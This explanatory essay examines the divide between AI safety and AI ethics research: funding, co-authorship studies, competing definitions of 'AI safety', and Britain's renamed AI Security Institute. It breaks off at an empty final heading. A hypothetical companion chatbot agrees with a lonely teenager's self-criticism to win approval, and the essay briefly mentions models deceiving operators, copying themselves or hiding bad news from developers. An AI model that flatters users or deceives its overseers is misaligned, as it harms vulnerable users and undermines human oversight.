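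The contest paid people to disagree with its organisers, which is a good defence against groupthink, but only about when transformative AI would arrive and how great the catastrophic risk was. An entrant could argue that the risk was tiny, but an essay on refused rental applications would not have answered the question. Entman describes a similar limit in the debate before the 1991 war with Iraq.

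Campos and Schiff describe the sources of AI safety funding in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI. Open Philanthropy started its AI risk programme the next year and had made $330 million in grants by 2023. The money paid to train young researchers, hold conferences, offer fellowships and support organisations such as MIRI.

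The $330 million is one foundation's total for AI safety. The figure is three years old and excludes whatever AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Without a matching figure for AI ethics, it is not enough to conclude that safety received more money overall, let alone that it took money from ethics.

The problem representation seems to have come before the money, since MIRI turned to the dangers of advanced AI in 2005, a decade before the large gifts. The donors and researchers who arrived around 2015 changed the remedy to experiments and close work with industry, because they were less pessimistic than MIRI about making AI safe and expected its abilities to grow more gradually. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought AI to public attention, and politicians were now willing to listen. The movement's members still feared a catastrophe, but they shifted much of their effort from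 technical research to policy.

AI safety's development outside universities had drawbacks. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. Campos and Schiff mention research posted on forums without formal peer review, and courses for students who lacked the usual prerequisites. Funders had few alternatives at first, since no university offered a degree in AI safety and nobody had a record of success in it.

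AI ethics grew as a branch of existing disciplines, including philosophy, sociology and law. Although it had few large private donors, it was unusually successful at getting governments to include its concerns in national strategies. Campos and Schiff report that policy documents on AI very often contain large sections on its ethical implications.

### How separate are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or security, held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of their 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. In the published version,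 the yearly count rises from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the number it matches from both lists. A paper with a score of 1 is labelled purely safety, and one with a score of 0 purely ethics. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. The researchers scored authors in the same way across all their papers. To study collaboration, they dropped authors with only one paper, which left 4,564 of the 20,690.

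The main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stay within one field. The figure is 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. Both differences from chance were statistically significant.

These percentages can all be right only if the network has just two kinds of author. For each tie between the fields, there are about 2.77 ties within safety (from the 73.5% figure) and 2.14 within ethics (from the 68.2% figure), so 4.91 of every 5.91 ties, or 83.1%, are within a field. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, count as mixed. The calculation must therefore either leave out their ties or assign each mixed author to one field, so 83.1% is not the share of all collaborations that stay within a field. It still indicates real separation among the ties it covers, because by the same arithmetic about half of them would have stayed within one field if the authors had paired up regardless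 of subject.

The labels are rough. "Explainability", "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as pure safety research. In a trial on 225 papers with known subjects, the keywords caught about 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41.3% and 56%. The language model filtered out many of the false positives, and in a sample of its decisions, more than 90% matched those of each of two human checkers. But it was used only to decide whether a paper belonged in the study, and keyword counts still determined whether the paper was labelled safety or ethics. The errors can also exaggerate the overlap between the fields. Someone with nine papers on breaking models' safeguards and one on detecting deepfakes would count as mixed, even though they work almost entirely on safety.

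Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In their detailed results, however, the 5% are the authors with the most co-authors. The researchers traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety authors to ethics authors, and 88.1% of these chains passed through this top 5%.

When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone, rather than from a few people who specifically bridge the two fields. Removing the 100 best-connected authors lowered the real figure to 81.8% and the shuffled one to 77.5%, so the links between the fields were no more fragile than links between arbitrary groups.

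Another test counted how many pairs of authors a chain of a given length could connect:

| Pair of authors | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Ethics and ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| Safety and ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Of the author pairs from different fields, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled, which is evidence of a gap between the fields. But at that distance, an ethics author was more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author, which suggests that ethics researchers are also poorly connected to one another.

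Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their data fit that explanation, but people also choose co-authors who work nearby or know the same mathematics. Co-authorship data can't distinguish between these reasons, and they leave out people who use each other's work without writing a paper together.

### What safety researchers publish

Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety by looking at a particular community. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) looked at research on the topic instead and identified a different field.

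They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential works. They then excluded papers that were off the subject, lacked a safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383. The search ended on 1 November 2023.

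They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that makes a classifier fail. Lack of monitoring and badly specified systems came next. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce a risk.

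Kasirzadeh concludes that AI safety belongs with aviation safety and drug safety. The remedies are therefore familiar, such as compulsory testing against attacks and a confidential database of near misses like the one pilots use. These remedies frame the problem as brittle technology already in use, and a legislator can support them without deciding whether machines might wipe out humanity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction drives away engineers and makes sceptics resist even ordinary safeguards.

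The review's choice of sources helps produce this picture. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and brings in a lot of work on noisy data. The review also left out forums such as LessWrong and most papers without peer review, where the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe does much of its writing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions.

An author's reasons may also be hard to infer from a paper's topic. Someone who fears extinction may study why a robot breaks a vase, because small failures are easier to experiment on. Ahmed and colleagues say that effective altruism is foundational to AI safety, using "AI safety" to mean a group of people and institutions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term for a body of published work when they say that AI safety is mostly engineering. Both claims can be correct, and using the second to refute the first would be equivocation.

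The subjects of the two fields may also be growing more similar. For the larger 2026 comparison, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Safety and ethics papers grew more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the ethics average. Some of this may come from researchers using AI to write, which makes their prose more alike. The comparison also relies on a strict division of papers by conference or laboratory, and only one of the two researchers assigned the detailed categories.

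They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and shifts in data, but the fields have different concerns about them. For example, if the housing model is given a new kind of application, a safety researcher asks how many more mistakes it makes, while an ethics researcher asks whether those mistakes mostly affect one group.

### Bias as a technical fault and a social one

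The same split appears in the study of bias, the largest subject in AI ethics. Inga Ulnicane's research on AI policy shows that governments and their advisers can frame bias as either a technical or a social problem. The technical framing calls for "debiasing", which means correcting the data or the algorithm, while the social framing calls for structural reform of the institutions that were treating people unequally before they used computers.

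Suppose the housing office has 900 eligible families, half of them from the poor district, and money to help 300. The model gives 100 grants to the poor district and 200 to the rest of the city. An engineer could adjust the model in a week so that each group gets 150. That would matter a great deal to the 50 extra families helped in the poor district, but the office would still turn away 600 families. A reformer would ask why the fund is so small, why the clerks behaved as they did, and whether tenants have any say in the rules.

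A lot of AI ethics research takes an engineering approach. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample of ethics papers, the risks that came up most often within the large category of discrimination and toxicity were biased automated decisions, followed by a lack of suitable fairness measures. A researcher who works on improving those measures may have more in common with a safety researcher who tests robustness than with a sociologist who studies evictions. Andrus and colleagues complained that fairness research presented a public problem as one for technical experts.

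### The distraction and tractability arguments

Critics of AI safety say it is a distraction. They argue, in Roytburg and Miller's summary, that talent, funding and attention are finite, and that focusing on unlikely catastrophes diverts them from harms already happening, mostly to marginalised people. On this view, justice for those people has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on racial and gender bias in face analysis, has been a prominent critic of effective altruism's influence on AI safety.

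The argument makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that catastrophe is unlikely, which is what the two fields disagree about. Someone who expects catastrophe within a few years will see present harms as serious and still think catastrophe more urgent. The second is that resources spent on one concern would otherwise go to the other. Whether this is true of money depends on the donor. Open Philanthropy funds many causes, and a grant it withheld from AI safety might have gone to one of those instead of to research on discrimination. Campos and Schiff describe how effective altruists argue over what would have happened without a grant. When critics said that the foundation's $30 million for OpenAI had sped up dangerous technology, defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere.

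The two fields more plausibly compete for attention, because ministers have limited time and a bill can cover only so much. Researchers have tested in experiments whether talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms.

Kasirzadeh takes a middle position. She thinks extinction is a legitimate research topic, but says that concentrating on it is harmful when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. In her view, visible short-term benefits can also sustain investment in research on long-term risks. This seems right for work that serves both purposes, such as better incident reporting. Her position is less helpful when a funder has to choose between a study of deceptive superintelligence and a legal clinic for people rejected by an algorithm.

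Critics of AI ethics argue that its recommendations are hard to act on. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Engineers told to make a system "just" or "inclusive" may not know what to change in the model or its training. They need to know who is being left out and how to tell when the problem is fixed.

This is unfair as a description of the whole field. The mitigation strategies that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh catalogue in ethics research fall into 79 detailed categories, including algorithmic audits, limits on data collection and interfaces that help people challenge a decision. The argument also assumes that a remedy should fit inside a machine-learning system. A right of appeal is a specific remedy outside the system, with a form, a deadline and a person who reads the file.

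AI safety also has vague goals. "Human values" is no easier to program than "justice". Campos and Schiff point out that people trying to prevent extinction get very little feedback, because an extinction can happen only once and nobody can be sure which measure prevented one that didn't happen. An auditor of the housing model can at least count refusals by district next month. The tractability argument does have force against recommendations that only name a value.

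### Attempts to join the fields

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson criticised the safety field as a "near-monoculture" and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. A Stanford workshop took up the same theme. Krueger points out that manufacturers may not pay for safety even when they know how to provide it. A sociotechnical approach can identify this market obstacle, which a researcher who looked only at the model would miss.

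Researchers who agree on the phrase "sociotechnical safety" still disagree about the method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left sociotechnical safety out of their comparison, partly because it was unclear what the term meant in practice or how it differed from existing safety research. They prefer to start with problems that both fields already study. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a broader approach that would count any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety.

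Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, conferences where reviewers from both fields assess the papers, and research that combines the fields' methods. One proposed test would require a model to resist attempts to break its safeguards and also to treat groups fairly. To combine methods, they suggest auditing a network for bias with the tools safety researchers use to examine its internal workings, which some researchers already do. They also suggest using participatory design to find out which human values a model should follow.

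Roytburg and Miller presented their findings at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They noted that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Better organisation won't remove every conflict. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Publication would let outsiders examine the model for discrimination without the company's permission, but it would also let anyone remove the safeguards against misuse. Safety and ethics researchers could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether to publish.

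## The dispute over a broad definition of AI safety

Another way to join the two fields is to define one broadly enough to include most of the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a study of biased lending would belong to the field just as much as a study of machines that escape human control.

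Under the proposal, researchers on both kinds of harm would publish in the same places, AI companies would stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders would consider applicants who never mention catastrophe. These remedies imply that the field's boundary is badly drawn and keeps out useful people and ideas.

### What researchers profess and what they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many safety researchers to agree with the Safety Conception. But they distinguish a group's manifest concept, which its members think they are using, from its operative concept, which determines how they sort cases. A café owner may sincerely say that everyone is welcome, yet ask only teenagers to leave after one drink. The owner's operative concept of a welcome customer is narrower than the manifest one.

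Harding and Kirk-Giannini identify two narrower conceptions of AI safety. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is concerned only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, describes a field concerned with accidents, misuse and other harm, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and recommend ways to reduce the risk. It excludes work that uses other methods, such as philosophical arguments that intelligent machines would seek power, or proposals to license the largest models.

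Much of their evidence consists of written definitions, which still show only what people profess. Researchers' publications are a better guide to the definitions they apply. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It used a deliberately narrow definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Of the 2,182 papers that met this definition, only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72%.

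Judged by topic, conference research on AI safety does not look especially focused on catastrophe, though fear of catastrophe could be why some researchers study the inside of neural networks. Of the safety papers, 94% used automated measurements and about 1% studied people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. A researcher can score a model's answers overnight, whereas a study of its users may take months, so convenience may have shaped the field as much as either conception of safety.

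### The argument for counting every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask which concept people should adopt. They want a definition of AI safety to explain what unites the work people already recognise as AI safety, and to help reduce harm from AI.

For the first purpose, they compare research on whether intelligent agents would seek power with research on detecting unusual inputs. The two have little in common except that both aim to prevent harm. The Catastrophic Conception explains less, because most technical safety research uses existing models and also applies to ordinary harms. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and a definition limited to catastrophe would hide this common cause. The Engineering Conception would exclude the research on power-seeking. A definition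 broader than preventing harm would include projects that have nothing in common.

For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities:

- In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much harm it expects them to prevent, and politicians consult experts according to what they know about preventing harm.
- In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts.
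- In the Engineering Scenario, any harm counts, but researchers must use engineering methods.

The two restricted communities would give some projects lower priority regardless of merit and exclude some knowledgeable people from political discussions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that any way of setting priorities other than the Safe Scenario's is likely to reduce harm less.

They also describe how a narrow definition can reward researchers for using the right vocabulary. If two teams ran similar experiments on a current model and only one added a paragraph about future systems, only that team would be doing AI safety under the Catastrophic Conception. Researchers who already worry about future systems are the most likely to add that paragraph, so the definition favours insiders.

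Someone who fears extinction may object that the Safe Scenario would neglect that risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on preventing catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it were the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it isn't.

### When a restriction can help

Their general claim rests on the fact that a rule barring some projects cannot help a funder who already knows what each would achieve. Suppose a fund can pay for one of three projects, which would prevent 30, 50 and 80 injuries. If a rule bars the best project, the fund can prevent at most 50 injuries, 30 fewer than it could have without the rule. Barring either of the other projects makes no difference.

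Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the community in the Safe Scenario ranks projects by merit, but adopting a definition would not make a community do this. A field that accepted the Safety Conception could still favour fashionable projects, and a field that cared only about catastrophe could choose carefully among the projects it allowed.

Merit also depends on how the funder measures harm. Imagine that one grant would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, and another would certainly save 20 lives by making chatbots refer suicidal users to a helpline. With eight billion people alive, the extinction grant would save 800 lives on average, 40 times as many, although it would almost certainly save nobody. The gap is far wider for a funder who counts future generations, but a funder who distrusts guesses about extinction will choose the chatbot grant. Both can say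 they chose on merit, so adopting the Safety Conception would not settle their main disagreement.

A broad definition also makes proposals harder to compare, because judging them takes different skills. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a network work together, only in the safety papers in their sample. Reviewers who can judge both circuit analysis and participatory design are probably rare, especially since Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together.

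Agreement also becomes harder as a group grows more varied. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes an American alliance against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws as "almost impossibly broad". It included child-safety groups, labour unions and populists, and was good at mobilising opposition. But Leicht argues that most of its members would never give up state laws in return for federal rules on AI safety in the narrow sense. A research field needs less agreement than a political alliance, though its leaders still have to decide what to ask governments for.

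The three scenarios also leave out people outside the safety field. If ethics researchers already study biased lending, that work still gets done when the safety field ignores it. A narrow definition does more harm overall only if the "AI safety" label would bring those researchers money or influence they could not otherwise get. That seems likely, given how much attention the field now gets from politicians.

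Better evidence for a wide definition comes from research that a narrow one keeps from the people who need it. Silva found papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers present these harms as ethics problems, even though they are side effects of safety measures. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms. Silva designed the categories to place most work on social bias under ethics, but the models coded each abstract's vocabulary separately. Engineers who build filters should know which users those filters silence, and a shared field would make that easier.

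### What the wide definition leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard questions about power, legitimacy and justice as separate from reducing harm. Tenants might ask who gave a private company power over their homes even if the housing office's model never made a mistake. Under the definition, retraining the model to prevent wrongful refusals is AI safety, but research on how to compensate the four hundred families is not, unless it also aims to prevent future harm. Explaining a refusal simply because the family deserves an explanation also falls outside the definition, as does work on the benefits AI might bring, such as new forms of political representation.

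Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention these exclusions to show that their definition is not trivially broad. AI safety research largely takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it, so work that challenges those assumptions often falls outside the field. This exclusion is awkward because nobody can rank projects by the harm they prevent without first deciding what counts as harm.

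The definition's "aims" requirement is also easy to meet. A company that improves its product's accuracy can truthfully say it aims to reduce harmful errors, and so claim to be doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that the Catastrophic Conception invites safetywashing, but their definition offers little protection against it.

### Concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the meaning of safety has changed but does not defend a definition of its own. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against less powerful children. The concept then crept horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and vertically to milder acts, including unintentional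 or one-off ones.

Fearnley and Habli take their baseline from safety science, the discipline behind international standards for equipment in cars and factories. Its usual definition of safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The definition allows some risk because engineers can rarely remove all of it, so an engineer can eventually declare a bridge safe enough. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) adds that acceptability is a social question, which the people exposed to a risk should help to answer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition has no threshold of acceptable risk, so there is nearly always some harm left to reduce.

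Compared with this baseline, the meaning of AI safety has expanded horizontally to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to milder ones, from severe psychological injury to anxiety and loneliness. By this standard, people who fear extinction have also broadened the term, though they often accuse others of doing so.

Which meaning of "AI safety" counts as the original depends on where the history starts. Krueger says that people worried about extinction widened the term themselves, so for them car crashes were a later addition. He adds in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that "AI existential safety" later became popular as a way to counter this dilution. Fearnley and Habli compare what safety engineers mean by "safety" with what many other people now mean by it, so some of the widening they describe may only reflect different people using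 the word. They attribute the widening largely to the technology, since chatbots can harm people in ways that older machines could not. The documents they quote show that the wider meanings are in use, but not why they spread.

Fearnley and Habli see benefits in a broader definition. A company that looks beyond physical injuries may notice how different risks interact. It could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry invented safety cases more than sixty years ago, and most still focus on physical harm. When "safe" could mean many things, developers have to specify which harms they considered, who might suffer them and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

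They also list drawbacks of a broad definition: quarrels between factions, a field with too much to cover and a word that may become too vague to use. After Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, John Tasioulas, who directed an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that its declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague definition also makes it easier to pass off more capable AI as safer AI.

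Habli proposes making AI safety "both expansive and specific" by including social harms while keeping the specialist methods that control physical and psychological harms. This is practical for a system that reads hospital scans, because engineers know its purpose and can list its hazards. It is harder for a general-purpose chatbot because, as Habli points out, developers of such systems often avoid specifying a purpose.

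### The argument of 2024

In March 2024, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the American president, invited experts to discuss what AI safety should include. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported the objections of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky wanted "different names" for preventing extinction and for making sure banks use AI to make fair loans, because different problems call for different thinking. He also guessed that bias researchers, most of whom he thought scorned extinction risk, were widening the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts", but he offered no evidence of this motive.

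Albergotti had a more practical objection. He asked readers to imagine the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also having to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. This is a good argument against giving one agency every task. It is weaker against a broad field of research, because a field can have specialists, as medicine has dermatologists and epidemiologists.

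Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that safety had always had a broad meaning and that Britain had narrowed it in 2023 with its plans for an AI Safety Institute. Tech Policy Press explains that the Blueprint's section on safe systems covered discrimination and bias, which supports her account of American policy. But Albergotti was describing the phrase "AI safety", which he said a small group had used for most of a decade to mean catastrophic risk, while Nelson was describing earlier work on safe algorithms by academics and companies' trust-and-safety teams, whatever they called it.

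Nelson argues for a broad definition of AI safety because companies and governments can use AI to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy. In her view, making AI safe includes protecting those values. The narrow definition also let companies take credit for safety selectively. She and Lazar noted in *AI safety on whose terms?* that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems.

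She also cited *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a speech that the American vice president gave in London on the first day of Britain's summit. Harris defined AI safety as addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk". After discussing weapons that could endanger humanity, Harris described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" This is equivocation, because losing healthcare may ruin or end one life, while an existential risk threatens humanity as a whole. The comparison makes a moral point but does not help anyone divide a budget. Harris also announced that ten philanthropies had committed $200 million to aims that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination, though they may have wanted to fund this work anyway.

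NAIAC agreed with Nelson. Its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) declared that "AI safety is expansive" and advised the new American AI Safety Institute to study simple decision systems as well as frontier models. It cited an estimate that 86% of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system could do, rather than how people interact with it or how it affects society, and called for public money to fill the gap. In a separate statement, NAIAC (2024) affirmed that attention to existential risk should not detract from existing risks, whereas Yudkowsky feared that attention to existing risks would detract from existential risk.

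So far, there is little sign that the broader definition of AI safety has displaced research on safety in the narrow sense. By Silva's count, narrow safety research grew from 1.5% of accepted conference papers in 2023 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics research stayed between 5% and 7%. But these figures include a lot of work with no direct bearing on extinction, and they don't measure political support.

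The greater danger of a broad definition may have been political. Someone who attended the March meeting worried that including subjects such as content moderation would make AI safety look like "woke AI" to conservatives. Krueger thinks the Trump administration and technology interests later used this association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Governments have since narrowed the term. The association with "woke AI" may have come from products rather than definitions, though. Google's Gemini had already depicted America's founding fathers as Black by the time of the meeting, which gave critics an example to use whatever the committee decided.

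### One chatbot under each definition

Nelson named young people's mental health as a safety issue with support in both American parties. Suppose a lonely 16-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every night. When he writes that his friends find him tiresome, it agrees and tells him it will always be there. He stops answering their messages, sleeps badly and feels worse each week, though he never thinks of harming himself. The company trained the chatbot on users' ratings, and users like replies that agree with them.

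The table shows what a funder might support under each definition discussed so far, and under the one in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), which limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an attacker.

| Definition of AI safety | Does the boy's distress count? | Research to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents (the 2016 agenda) | Yes, if the company did not intend it | Rewards based on how users feel a week later |
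| Alignment with the operator (Christiano) | Only if the chatbot is not trying to do what the company wants | Training it to follow the company's intentions |
| Goals distinct from general ability (Ren and colleagues) | Yes, if better models will not solve the problem | Reducing flattery, which grew worse in more capable models |
| Catastrophic Conception | Only as a clue to future dangers | Whether stronger models could manipulate people on a large scale |
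| Engineering Conception | Yes | Hazard analysis, monitoring and limits on use |
| Safety-science baseline (Fearnley and Habli) | Probably not, until it becomes severe | Detecting users at risk of serious psychological injury |
| Freedom from unacceptable risk (Habli) | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | A safety case that teenagers and parents help to assess |
| Unintended harm without an attacker (*AI Safety vs. AI Security*) | Yes, but not if someone made the chatbot cruel on purpose | Reliable behaviour in long, ordinary conversations |
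| Safety Conception (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Yes | Any of these, plus long-term studies of users and work on regulation |

Many of these projects examine only the chatbot. Researchers would have to follow teenagers for months and compare users with similar non-users to find out whether the chatbot made the boy lonelier or whether lonely teenagers simply use it more. Such studies are rare in safety research. The breadth of the Safety Conception has a clear practical benefit here, because it would let them compete for safety funding.

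Lawmakers face a similar choice. Child safety became a political flashpoint, as Leicht describes it in *AI & Child Safety*, after a teenager's suicide that ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged. A ban on companion chatbots for children might protect them. But in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, worries about a patchwork of laws that target different risks in different ways. Yudkowsky's advice to think about different problems differently is sound when their causes differ. But if a tendency to please people both harms children and leads a stronger model to hide bad news from its developers, better training might help with both problems.

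The remedy can also hurt someone else. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that traditionally supports engineering to protect life and property. It extended safety to the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies, often in conditions that violate international labour standards. If the company improves its chatbot by paying such workers to read thousands of cruel conversations, the boy may sleep better, but the work may disturb the workers' own sleep. The Safety Conception covers both harms because it includes both the development and deployment of AI, but a funder would still have to decide how to weigh them.

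## Safety institutes renamed: Britain, the United States and their network

Governments had to choose between broad and narrow definitions of AI safety when they set up institutes to test advanced models. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. By June 2025 both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, and the international network they belonged to did the same that December.

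A government can change an institute's name and its work independently, so the institutes' mandates, teams and grants are better evidence than their names of what each government thought the problem was.

### Britain's remit in 2023

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team to evaluate the most capable models. The government launched it on 2 November 2023, as the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park ended. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

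The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) filled in the details. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and listed four subjects for early evaluations:

- Dual-use capabilities, which could help people commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or acquire weapons
- Societal impacts, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
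- System safety and security, such as how well a model's safeguards resist attack
- Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

The British institute was a team of government scientists who would examine models before and after release, which suggests that the government saw the main problem as a lack of knowledge about the models. AI companies did most of the testing of advanced models themselves, and outsiders could not verify their results. DSIT gave the institute no power to regulate and did not want it to declare any system "safe". If the government had thought the main problem was reckless companies, it would probably have asked for licences or fines.

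Six days after the launch, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, whether he had a definition of safety. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), his answer covered what powerful systems can do, who has access to them and how to limit that access. It also covered how far a system's actions match its user's intentions. When the chair, Greg Clark, asked whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, Clifford replied, "I think it is a safety risk."

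Bias doesn't fit easily into either part of Clifford's definition. If a letting agent wants tenants with foreign names at the bottom of a list and a model puts them there, the model is doing what its user intends, and it has no dangerous ability that anyone would think of restricting. Clifford included bias because he expected AI to become part of most social and economic processes, so he counted anything that could cause social harm.

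The summit's most specific commitment was narrower. Clifford told the MPs that nine AI companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. He said the companies could not do this well alone because they lacked knowledge of the worst cyber and biological threats, and because competition would tempt them to release models early. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but it had no significant rival at the time. An independent laboratory could avoid commercial pressure, so only the lack of secret knowledge explains why a government had to do the testing itself. That reason does not apply to bias, because checking whether a model marks down foreign names does not require a security clearance.

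### What changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change". The announcement also gave it a new team and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) repeated both points ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the new chair of the committee that had questioned Clifford.

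The table compares the 2023 priorities with Kyle's letter and with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the name change.

| Subject | Priorities in November 2023 | Kyle's letter | Later research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Included, with a new team | Crime included; child abuse material under study |
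| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not among the six risk areas |
| Manipulation and psychological harm | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| Wider effects on society | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Included |

The new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its mandate therefore covered more work on crime and less on fairness. The OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, attributes the new name to "a broader mandate" that covers both safety and security. But DSIT had written in 2023 that both were in scope.

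Kyle probably excluded freedom of speech to reassure people who suspected that safety testing was a cover for censorship. The exclusion is otherwise odd, since freedom of speech was not one of the four priorities of 2023.

Loss of control remained a concern after the renaming, although it can happen without a criminal or foreign enemy. Near the end of his letter, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a research review that Britain had commissioned at the 2023 summit.

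### The critics and the institute's reply

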